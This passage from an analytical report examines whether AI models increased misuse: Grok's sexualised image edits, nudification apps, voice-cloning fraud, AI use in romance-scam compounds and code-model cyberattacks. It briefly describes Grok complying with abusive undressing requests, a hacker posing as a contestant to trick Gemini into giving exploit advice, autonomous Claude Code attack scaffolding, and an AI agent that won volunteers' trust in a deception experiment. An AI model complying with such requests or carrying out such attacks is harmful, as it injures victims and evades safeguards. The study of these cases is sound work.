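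The reporters' estimate works out to 8,300 sexualised images an hour, and the center's to 11,400. Booth cites a third estimate of 6,700 an hour. The three differ by less than a factor of two despite their different methods and dates, so there is little doubt about the scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was producing 43,000 sexualised images about every five hours, though a video takes more work to make than a single picture.

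The number of images that were misuse is much less certain. The center did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether Grok had started from a photograph. A picture of an imaginary woman on a beach would count towards the three million. Women protested after finding altered pictures of themselves, which shows that much of the output was abuse, but no one has measured the share for those weeks.

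Ordinary use of the image tool also grew. If 35 percent of the center's 4.6 million images were not sexualised, Grok made about 147,000 non-sexualised images a day. In the nine days before Musk's post, it had made 35,000 images a day of all kinds, so ordinary image-making rose at least fourfold. X's head of product also reported record engagement in early January, without mentioning the images. The same convenience attracted both ordinary users and abusers, and sexualised images rose at least as fast as the rest, probably faster.

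A sudden gain in image quality can't explain a fourteenfold rise within days. Specialised tools had also been able to undress people in photographs for years. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that those tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place in a large platform. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of the editing button, Musk's publicity, the public replies and Grok's compliance, because they all came together. ChatGPT and Gemini could edit photographs too, but they refused such requests in the Reuters tests. An editing feature therefore makes mass abuse possible but doesn't always lead to it.

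### What happened after the restrictions

X's paywall sharply reduced the number of images. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban on revealing clothing the following week, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is consistent with the steep fall AI Forensics measured in images of people in minimal attire.

The center's 65 percent and the 3 percent that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March are based on different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the fall in abuse. The earlier figure includes any realistic person in swimwear, while the later one counts only cases with both a real person and a sexualising request. Still, the change is far too large for definitions alone to explain easily, and it lasted for weeks after the most intense publicity.

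The restrictions did less about existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Some remained available through their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

Researchers also can't say how much abuse moved to Grok's own app and website, where outsiders could not sample it, so the fall on X is poor evidence about the total number of victims. Governments added to the pressure from X's rules and the public outrage. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and several governments opened investigations.

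### Nudification tools and the EU ban

Nudification tools are apps, websites and chat bots that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They combine three of the abilities in question by editing a photograph, depicting a real person and producing nudity. Many have now added the fourth and can turn a publicly available photograph into a sexual video, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, so one application increasingly does what used to take several programs.

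Ease of use seems to matter more here than the best quality a tool can produce. Some of the abuse images the foundation sees come from offenders with powerful computers who have spent months learning complicated methods. Few people will do that. A nudification website needs only a photograph, so a schoolchild who wants to humiliate a classmate can commit the same kind of abuse. This fits the bottleneck view, because the website removes the need for skill and patience, which are scarce.

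Figures on victims come from Report Remove, a British service where people under 18 can report sexual images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026, about twice the 2025 monthly rate. Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of those from 2026.

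These numbers are a better measure of harm to real people than a count of files, since each report comes from a child who has seen or feared such an image. But the numbers are small and depend on whether children know about the service. The form began asking about fakes only in 2025, so part of the increase may come from greater familiarity with the question. A child may also suspect AI when someone used ordinary editing software. Still, for these effects to explain a doubling, many more children would have had to change how they report.

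The European Union's ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July. General image models remain legal, so the ban should barely affect most people who make pictures for work or amusement.

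The ban is too new to have produced evidence, but it allows a test of whether the easy supply of such apps has been driving the abuse. If it has, reports from victims should fall in EU countries compared with similar countries that have no ban. Britain could serve as a comparison only briefly, because its government is also preparing a ban. If reports don't fall, offenders may have moved to apps run from outside the EU, to general image editors with weak safeguards, or to the model variants already on their computers. Counting the apps that disappear from app stores would not show which of these happened, so researchers would need to ask victims in each country the same questions before and after the ban.

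## Whether better voice models led to more fraud

Creating the image is most of the crime when someone makes a fake nude, but a fraudster who imitates a voice on the phone must also find a victim, tell a story that frightens or flatters them, and get the money out. A better voice model improves only the imitation. If poor imitation was holding fraudsters back, impersonation fraud should have surged once convincing voice cloning became cheap. Otherwise, they may have adopted the new tools without committing many more crimes.

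### ElevenLabs and the New Hampshire call

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a public test of software that let users upload a short recording of almost anyone and hear typed text read in that person's voice. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) describes the recording as a few minutes long, though the company advertised that little more than one minute was enough.

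By the end of the month, members of the forum 4chan were sharing clips in which the actor Emma Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf* and the commentator Ben Shapiro seemed to make racist remarks about a congresswoman. Vice found a link to the ElevenLabs test in a post containing many such clips, and the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". The clips were hateful hoaxes, not frauds, and may have appeared so quickly because a hoax needs only the voice.

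ElevenLabs considered checking users' identity documents or reviewing every cloning request by hand, but chose lighter measures. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content.

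A year later, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote in the state's primary. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, traced the audio to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs then suspended the user responsible. Cloning already required a credit card by then, but the requirement hadn't deterred this person.

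The detection tool did no better at first, giving a recording of the call a 2 percent chance of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs' software. It raised this to 84 percent only after Pindrop had cleaned up the sound. A moderator on the company's support forum explained that the tool needed the original audio file, which a fraud victim will rarely have. The next month, US regulators made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes.

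Meanwhile, ordinary use was growing quickly. ElevenLabs said its customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in the twelve months to January 2024, roughly the period since the public test began. Its chief executive told Murphy and colleagues that 99 percent of the use cases the company saw were positive. If the other 1 percent were harmful and made up 1 percent of the audio, they would amount to about half a million one-minute clips. But the 99 percent figure is the company's own impression, from a time when five employees handled moderation. A figure for a single year also can't show whether the harmful share was rising or falling.

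### What holding back Voice Engine achieved

In late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its test, OpenAI built a comparable model called Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company at first used the model only for a few preset voices recorded by professional actors, which it offered in ChatGPT from September 2023 and to outside developers from that November.

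On March 29, 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* said that a few trusted partners were testing custom voices but that the company would not release them widely for now. Partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it.

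The cautious release meant that fewer people benefited from the technology. One young patient's speech had been impaired by a brain tumour, and in a trial, doctors used audio from a school project to give her a version of her old voice.

OpenAI has since loosened the restrictions slowly. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to custom voices but still limited them to eligible customers. By October 2026, according to its documentation, OpenAI let any API customer design a new voice by describing it in words. Copying a particular person's voice from a recording still required approval and a second recording of that person reading a consent statement.

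A fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could still use another company's product. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* tested six cloning products and found that four lacked basic protection against cloning someone's voice without permission. The four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). They asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. A fifth, Descript, asked for a recorded consent statement, but the testers thought users could easily get round it. xAI now offers cloning too, from a clip of up to two minutes.

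OpenAI's decision to delay a wide release probably kept abuse off its own service without preventing much fraud overall. OpenAI had hoped that banks would use the delay to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. But ElevenLabs had started selling voice cloning to the public fourteen months before OpenAI's announcement, so the delay could not give banks time to adapt before the technology was available. The best argument for the delay is that OpenAI's model needed only a 15-second sample. Far more people have 15 seconds of clear speech online than have several minutes, so a wide release might have added new victims even with rivals on the market. It is hard to know whether it would have, because fraud statistics don't record how much audio an offender had.

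### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first from its internet crime centre to give a total for AI-related complaints. The centre had flagged synthetic media since 2022, but according to its tables, it did not record the broader AI label in 2023 or 2024. In 2025 it applied the label to 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2 percent. These accounted for $893 million of $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3 percent.

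The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake AI trading scheme could get the label even if the scammer never used AI. Such complaints could inflate the total considerably, because investment scams make up 71 percent of the labelled losses.

The label also misses every victim who didn't notice the AI. Investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total, but those with the label accounted for only $632 million, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would also appear if most investment swindlers didn't use AI. People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6 percent of their complaints, a lower share than among complainants in general, even though they are the obvious targets for a caller posing as a grandchild.

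Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble are the best-known form of voice-cloning fraud. People reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI, or about one dollar in every 4,000 of all reported losses. Many victims may be too embarrassed to complain, but even if the true losses were fifty times higher, they would still be much smaller than the $2.1 billion that people reported losing to fake technical support.

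### Impersonation fraud with and without AI

Some AI-assisted fraud only replaces fraud that would have used older methods, so the trend in all impersonation fraud matters more than the trend in fraud labelled as AI-assisted. Four of the FBI's categories consist largely of impersonation. In business email compromise, the offender usually poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Crime type | Complaints 2023 | Complaints 2024 | Complaints 2025 | AI-related in 2025 |
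|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | 260 (0.8 percent) |
| Technical and customer support | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 | 574 (1.2 percent) |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | 135 (0.5 percent) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | 626 (2.7 percent) |
| All four | 91,062 | 92,721 | 128,145 | 1,595 (1.2 percent) |

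Complaints in the four categories rose by 2 percent in 2024, the second year of cheap voice cloning, and then by 38 percent in 2025. Even if none of the crimes in 2025's AI-related complaints would have happened without AI, they would account for less than 5 percent of that year's increase. AI could account for the whole increase only if just one in 22 AI-assisted crimes was labeled as AI-related, which would be a large undercount but is possible.

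Voice quality explains the pattern across categories less well. A cloned voice helps most when the victim knows the person being imitated, as when an employee hears the boss ask for a transfer. But business email compromise grew by only 16 percent, the least of the four categories, and had the smallest AI-related share. Complaints about government impersonation nearly doubled, but few people know what a particular tax official sounds like, so a confident caller can succeed without a cloned voice.

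Some of the 2025 jump may also come from changes in reporting or classification. Complaints about threats of violence more than tripled that year and harassment complaints rose 85 percent, though voice cloning has no obvious connection to either.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects complaints separately, but its headline figures sort fraud by type, contact method and payment, not by whether the offender used AI. Reported losses to all fraud rose 25 percent in 2024 to $12.5 billion, of which $2.95 billion went to impostors, according to the FTC. Total losses reached $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Impostor losses grew more slowly, by nearly 20 percent to $3.5 billion, and FTC (2026) counted more than a million reports of such scams. Impostors' share of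 all fraud losses therefore fell slightly, from 24 to 22 percent, in a year when voice models were improving.

The FBI and the FTC report very different growth in losses from government impersonation. Losses almost doubled in the FBI's figures for 2025, from $406 million to $798 million. They rose by about 6 percent in the FTC's, from $866 million to $920 million, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Reports $3.5 Billion Lost to Imposter Scams in 2025* (2026). Neither series is therefore precise enough to reveal a modest effect of AI. The FTC's count of government-impostor reports did rise by 40 percent, but the agency attributed this partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a voice.

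One change in the official data supports the idea that scams became more convincing. The number of fraud reports to the FTC barely changed in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. Better AI voices or writing could have contributed to this rise, but so could a shift towards social media, where reported scam losses in 2025 were eight times those of 2020, according to the FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026).

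The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) found that costly scams against older adults still depend on a phone call, because a live conversation creates fear and keeps the victim from talking to anyone who could help. The caller needs a plausible manner and enough time, and criminal call centres had both long before 2023.

### What AI does in romance scams

Complaints come from victims, who see only one side of the crime. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

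The scams combine romance with fake investments and have three stages. Workers first send many messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. Over weeks or months, they build a friendship or romance with those who remain. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victim to pay into a fraudulent investment site, which shows invented profits and blocks withdrawals. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent worked on the first two stages.

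All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators used it to suggest replies to victims' messages, polish clumsy drafts, or translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. They also used face-swapping software in short video calls meant to prove they were who they claimed to be. These tools replace writing skill, language ability and some labour.

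Senior gang members still handled the final stage themselves. They have to improvise when a victim resists, and they also run the fake investment sites and launder the proceeds. Insiders considered this work too important to leave to a machine. Gressel and colleagues also found no gang that had automated the whole relationship-building stage, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

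If AI took over all the chatting in that Myanmar division, it would do the work of about 260 people and leave about 40 in their current jobs. The gang would save money, but it could defraud more victims only if those 40 had time to spare or it retrained some of the others, though syndicates reserve the final stage for their most skilled staff.

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 volunteers, most of them from a university community, to find out whether AI could do the chatting. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were human. One was a person, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that made typing errors, paused before answering and started conversations. The volunteers reported significantly more trust in the agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent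 did so for the agent, compared with 18 percent for the human.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 3 and 18 percent of the time, depending on how many people were in both groups. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a different app from the agent's. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The experiment makes it credible that a model from early 2025 could do the middle stage of the scam, but it provides no evidence that AI raises the amount of money stolen.

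Filters are unlikely to stop romance scams, since the messages look friendly. None of the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tried correctly identified any romance scams, although Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 percent of simulated tax scams in the same study.

The interviews also suggest that the FBI's AI label misses much of the fraud that involves AI. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes most such scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If the 34 insiders' habits are typical, AI played some part in most of those losses. That would be many times the $632 million in investment fraud that carries the label.

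Losses did not accelerate as the gangs adopted ChatGPT. Reported losses to all investment fraud rose by $2.0 billion (44 percent) in 2024 and by $2.1 billion (32 percent) in 2025. Complaints grew faster in the second year, rising by 21 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. That would fit with AI helping gangs reach more people while the supply of skilled closers, who persuade victims to send money, stayed limited. But complaints rose in nearly every FBI category in 2025, so the increase is only weak evidence for this explanation.

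### A lag, a fixed share or an early threshold

The evidence on voice models best fits the idea that misuse depends more on passing an early quality threshold than on later improvements. One company's models were already good enough for hoaxes in January 2023, and a year later its software was good enough to imitate a president over the telephone. Later models sound more natural and work in more languages, but official figures show no matching rise in the types of fraud where a familiar voice should help most.

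The most serious alternative is that criminals may have needed two years to build voice cloning into their operations, and the 2025 rise in impersonation complaints is the start of the effect. The FBI's 2026 figures will provide a second year of AI-labelled complaints. If cloning is the cause, distress calls and payment fraud against businesses should grow faster than scams by strangers. A rise only in the number of complaints labelled as AI would be weak evidence, because victims are also becoming more likely to suspect AI.

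We can't yet test whether fraudsters are a fixed share of voice-model users, because we don't have several years of figures for both AI-assisted fraud and voice use. Total fraud gives a rough idea of the added harm. If, for illustration, voice use grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, the 41 percent rise in the four impersonation categories would imply an elasticity of about 0.15. AI-assisted fraud could still have grown tenfold within that total as offenders replaced scripts and human translators with AI.

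The next large change may come from cheaper models rather than better ones. The insiders had not automated mainly because forced labour cost less than a model, and Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids on compounds to reverse that. A gang that no longer needs a building full of captive workers would be easier to start and harder to find, even if its messages were no more persuasive.

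## Whether code models produce more attackers or more harmful ones

Romance-scam gangs had little reason to automate while captive workers cost less than a model. Hacking needs labour too, but hackers take years to train, so a model that can write and run code may change hacking more. It could bring in people who couldn't attack anyone before, or let existing attackers do more. If most of the change comes from newcomers, the number of attackers should rise while the typical case stays minor. If it comes from existing attackers, their number should stay fairly steady while they hit more victims or hurt each one more.

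Code is also the field where misuse most resembles ordinary use. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and the search looks the same when someone plans to exploit it. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in August 2025 a hacker linked to China posed as a contestant in a hacking competition to trick Gemini, Google's model, into giving advice on exploiting particular software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. The flaw reports alone would have looked like honest work.

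### From suggested code to agents

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came out in 2021. Copilot and the chatbots that followed handled one step at a time. A person still had to run the code, notice when it failed and ask again. Someone who couldn't program could easily get stuck there, which fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that AI coding tools mostly helped forum members who already knew how to program.

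In 2025 attackers began to build models into their software. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found Russian government hackers attacking Ukraine with malware that queried a language model for commands while it ran, the first time the group had seen this in a live operation. That November, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The February 2026 edition, however, described the last months of 2025 mainly in terms of productivity gains. By May, the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use.

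Each edition leads with whatever is newest, so the series is better for dating techniques than for judging how common they are.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on people who misuse a code model. Anthropic published the study, which covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because investigators had recorded enough detail to match each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

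Two-thirds of the users had Claude help them develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. About 80 percent worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Adding keeps the score high for a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victims, whom Anthropic wants to catch early. Multiplying by an impact of zero would give that person a score of zero.

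The disadvantage of adding is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed. A high score doesn't always mean misuse either. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program, which would still score well above zero.

The share of the users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months.

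### A change in the mix

Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this only with shares. They don't give the number of accounts in each half of the year, so readers can't tell whether the number of dangerous users grew. Suppose there were 400 accounts in the first half, 134 of them medium risk or higher and 266 low risk. The share of riskier accounts would reach 56.1 percent if that group stayed at 134 while the low-risk group shrank to 105. It would also reach 56.1 percent if the low-risk group stayed at 266 and the riskier group grew to 340, about 2.5 times its earlier size.

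Neither case gives a misuse rate, because calculating one requires the number of people who used Claude for ordinary programming in the same months. If ordinary use had grown fivefold, the rate of dangerous misuse would have fallen by about half, even with 340 dangerous users.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The share would rise by exactly this much if the real mix of offenders stayed the same but investigators became 2.5 times as likely to document a dangerous user and no more likely to document a minor one. Better automatic blocking could have a similar effect, because a minor offender whom a filter stops at once leaves little for investigators to record, and the study excluded accounts with too little detail.

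The users' requests changed too, which suggests that some of the rise is real. Attempts to list the accounts on a victim's network became 8.9 percent more common, and automated data theft 6.2 percent. Requests to build attack tools fell by 12 percent and requests for phishing by 8.6 percent. These are modest shifts towards work that happens after a break-in, and investigators would also see them if they had become better at noticing such work.

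### Why skill predicts so little

If AI mainly strengthened expert hackers, the most skilled users should have had by far the highest scores. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and found that its correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of different methods a user employed was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

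This study and the forum research, in which skill mattered a great deal, looked at different people, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The forums include novices who tried an AI tool, had no success and gave up. They may never have done enough to get banned, let alone to leave a detailed record.

The selection of accounts could also hide a real link. If investigators notice accounts whose users are either highly skilled or doing something dangerous, the sample leaves out unskilled, harmless users. The unskilled users who remain are all dangerous, so skill appears to matter less than it does among attackers in general. Because the score doesn't measure success, a novice who asks for alarming things can score as highly as an expert who gets them done. The 0.28 is reasonable evidence that novices now attempt serious attacks, but poor evidence that they succeed as often as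 experts.

### Anthropic's individual cases

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. The suspected state-sponsored group behind it broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 catalogued methods. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's danger to the scaffolding, the software the attackers built around the model. It let Claude Code carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next, instead of suggesting commands for a person to run.

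The whole campaign would add one to a count of attackers. If AI lets a few groups do this much, harm could rise a lot while the number of attackers barely changes.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or novel, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Almost none involved its most capable, Mythos-class models. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist then built a search engine for looking up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. Two of the operators of a Chinese espionage effort against about 50 organisations were undergraduates. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased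 Claude model.

Anthropic argues that operations on this scale used to require a team. That is plausible, but the report can't show how many lone attackers tried the same thing and failed. The attacks it describes were of familiar kinds, relying on stolen passwords, outdated equipment and phishing. Anthropic thinks AI has mainly made attacks easier to carry out and left what an attacker can gain largely unchanged. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

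Several of these attackers ran Claude on access keys stolen from paying customers, and the activist did so for a month. Until someone notices, Anthropic records this misuse as the customer's ordinary use, so it is left out of the misuse count and slightly inflates the count of legitimate uses.

### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google can see attacks that involve other companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on Google's tracking of hackers, and on activity that Google's defences caught. In the report's main case, according to CyberInsider, an attacker took under six hours to build and launch an automated campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. The campaign ran from a victim's cloud account. The OECD's incident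 monitor gave the entire report a single entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026).

In September, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully automated system to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in real attacks. Two months later, it reported what it believes is the first attack with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attackers' system watches for security updates to common software, works out from each change what the flaw was, and writes and launches an attack. Using this method is easier than discovering a zero-day, because the update points to the flaw. The targets included French media and education websites, and the tools left conspicuous traces.

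According to the November report, Google found attackers exploiting 22 zero-days in August 2026. The rate had been 11 a month earlier in the year and averaged eight a month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 450 months, so chance is a poor explanation. But the zero-days may not be independent, because attackers sometimes use several in one campaign, and Google may have singled out August because it was unusually high. Otto doesn't say how many of the 22 involved AI.

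| Source | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts with detailed records | Ordinary use, undetected offenders, users of other models |
| Anthropic's account of the November 2025 campaign | One operation | How common such operations are |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Notable or novel operations | Typical misuse, failed imitators |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026 | Cases from investigations, tracking and its own defences | Attacks that Google and its clients didn't notice |
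| Google's November 2026 report | New techniques, and exploited zero-days per month | The share of zero-days that involved AI |

### Breach statistics and slow adoption

Companies that sell AI or security products have reasons to publicise striking cases. Statistics on all break-ins are a useful check because they include attacks in which nobody used AI.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises findings from more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant spent investigating incidents in 2025. Attackers were using AI, but Kutscher does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. This assessment is more credible because Mandiant belongs to Google, which had been warning about AI-enabled attacks all year.

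Mandiant's data also include a change that one could easily credit to AI but that had other causes. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another gang, which then demands a ransom. The median time to the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, with the first gang installing the second gang's tools during the break-in.

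Verizon's annual breach report is based on a wider range of incidents. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches in 2025 began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon links this to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. However, in Mandiant's investigations, exploited flaws had been the most common way in for six years running. That run began well before AI agents could write working attacks, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason that flaws lead Verizon's list.

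Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data used in the 832-account study, so Verizon's findings on attackers' use of AI are not independent of that study. Attackers mostly used Claude to carry out well-known techniques faster. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

Both annual reports are good evidence that adoption was slow through 2025, but they don't cover the agents of 2026. The forum research extends into 2026 and still found small-time criminals using AI mainly for everyday programming. Some demand for AI among criminals is clear, since Anthropic describes gangs that specialise in stealing and reselling access to models. But some of the gangs' customers may just want cheap access, or live where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

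### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

H = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage per success. The December 2025 risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* use this breakdown. As noted earlier, AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios, and none of the four factors dominated.

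Those estimates rest on little human judgment. The research team approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the human experts predicted a much larger rise in risk than the model did.

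AI raised the estimated risk most for amateur phishing, but lowered it in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers. However, they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed some extreme losses and lowered the average. The two declines may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

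Attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals would lack the computers and other infrastructure for many more attacks and would worry about the police. The cases from 2026 suggest otherwise. Attackers got computing power by using their victims' cloud accounts and AI keys, and the most noticeable change was in how many targets one person or small group could handle. But Anthropic and Google chose those cases because they were striking, so the risk models may still be right about the average criminal.

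The other three factors have less evidence behind them. Nobody has a reliable count of attackers. The activist got into 14 of 42 organisations, or one in three, but we have no comparable figure for similar attackers without AI. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, according to Otto. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. AI can therefore raise A while lowering p, and anyone who counted attack programs would have greatly overestimated the danger.

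An IBM study of 602 breached organisations put the average cost of a breach at about $6 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The largest breach in the study exposed 115,380 records. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. If AI makes the very largest breaches more common, IBM's average will not reflect the change.

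On present evidence, code models have probably made some attackers more harmful by letting them reach more victims. There is weaker evidence that they have greatly increased the number of attackers or the damage to each victim.

### How harm can rise while the misuse rate falls

In an example with invented numbers, the use of code models grows tenfold between two years, the number of attackers doubles, and each factor in an attack's harm gets somewhat worse. Every attempted attack counts as one misuse.

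| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 100 million | 1 billion | 10-fold |
| Attackers (N) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2-fold |
| Attempts per attacker (A) | 10 | 15 | 1.5-fold |
| Chance of success (p) | 5 percent | 10 percent | 2-fold |
| Damage per success (D) | $50,000 | $100,000 | 2-fold |
| Misuses per million tasks | 100 | 30 | down 70 percent |
| Total harm | $25 million | $300 million | 12-fold |

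Attempts at misuse triple, from 10,000 to 30,000, while use grows tenfold, which gives an elasticity of 0.48. The misuse rate therefore falls by 70 percent, and a company that published only this rate could truthfully report an improvement. But successful attacks rise from 500 to 3,000, and total harm grows faster than use, with an elasticity of 1.08.

None of the four changes is larger than a doubling, and no attacker crosses a dramatic threshold. We would expect this pattern if AI helps a little with everything, as the risk models estimate. It would be hard to spot in threat-intelligence reports, which focus on unusual cases, or in any statistic that tracks a single factor.

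### Defensive gains

A fair comparison must also include defenders, who use the same models to find and repair flaws. Suppose each coding task in the example brings a benefit of $1. Harm then rises from 25 percent of the benefit in the first year to 30 percent in the second. If defenders use AI to repair flaws faster and cut an attack's chance of success from 10 percent to 4 percent, total harm in the second year is $120 million instead of $300 million, or 12 percent of the benefit. The lower harm already includes this $180 million gain, so adding it to the benefits would count it twice.

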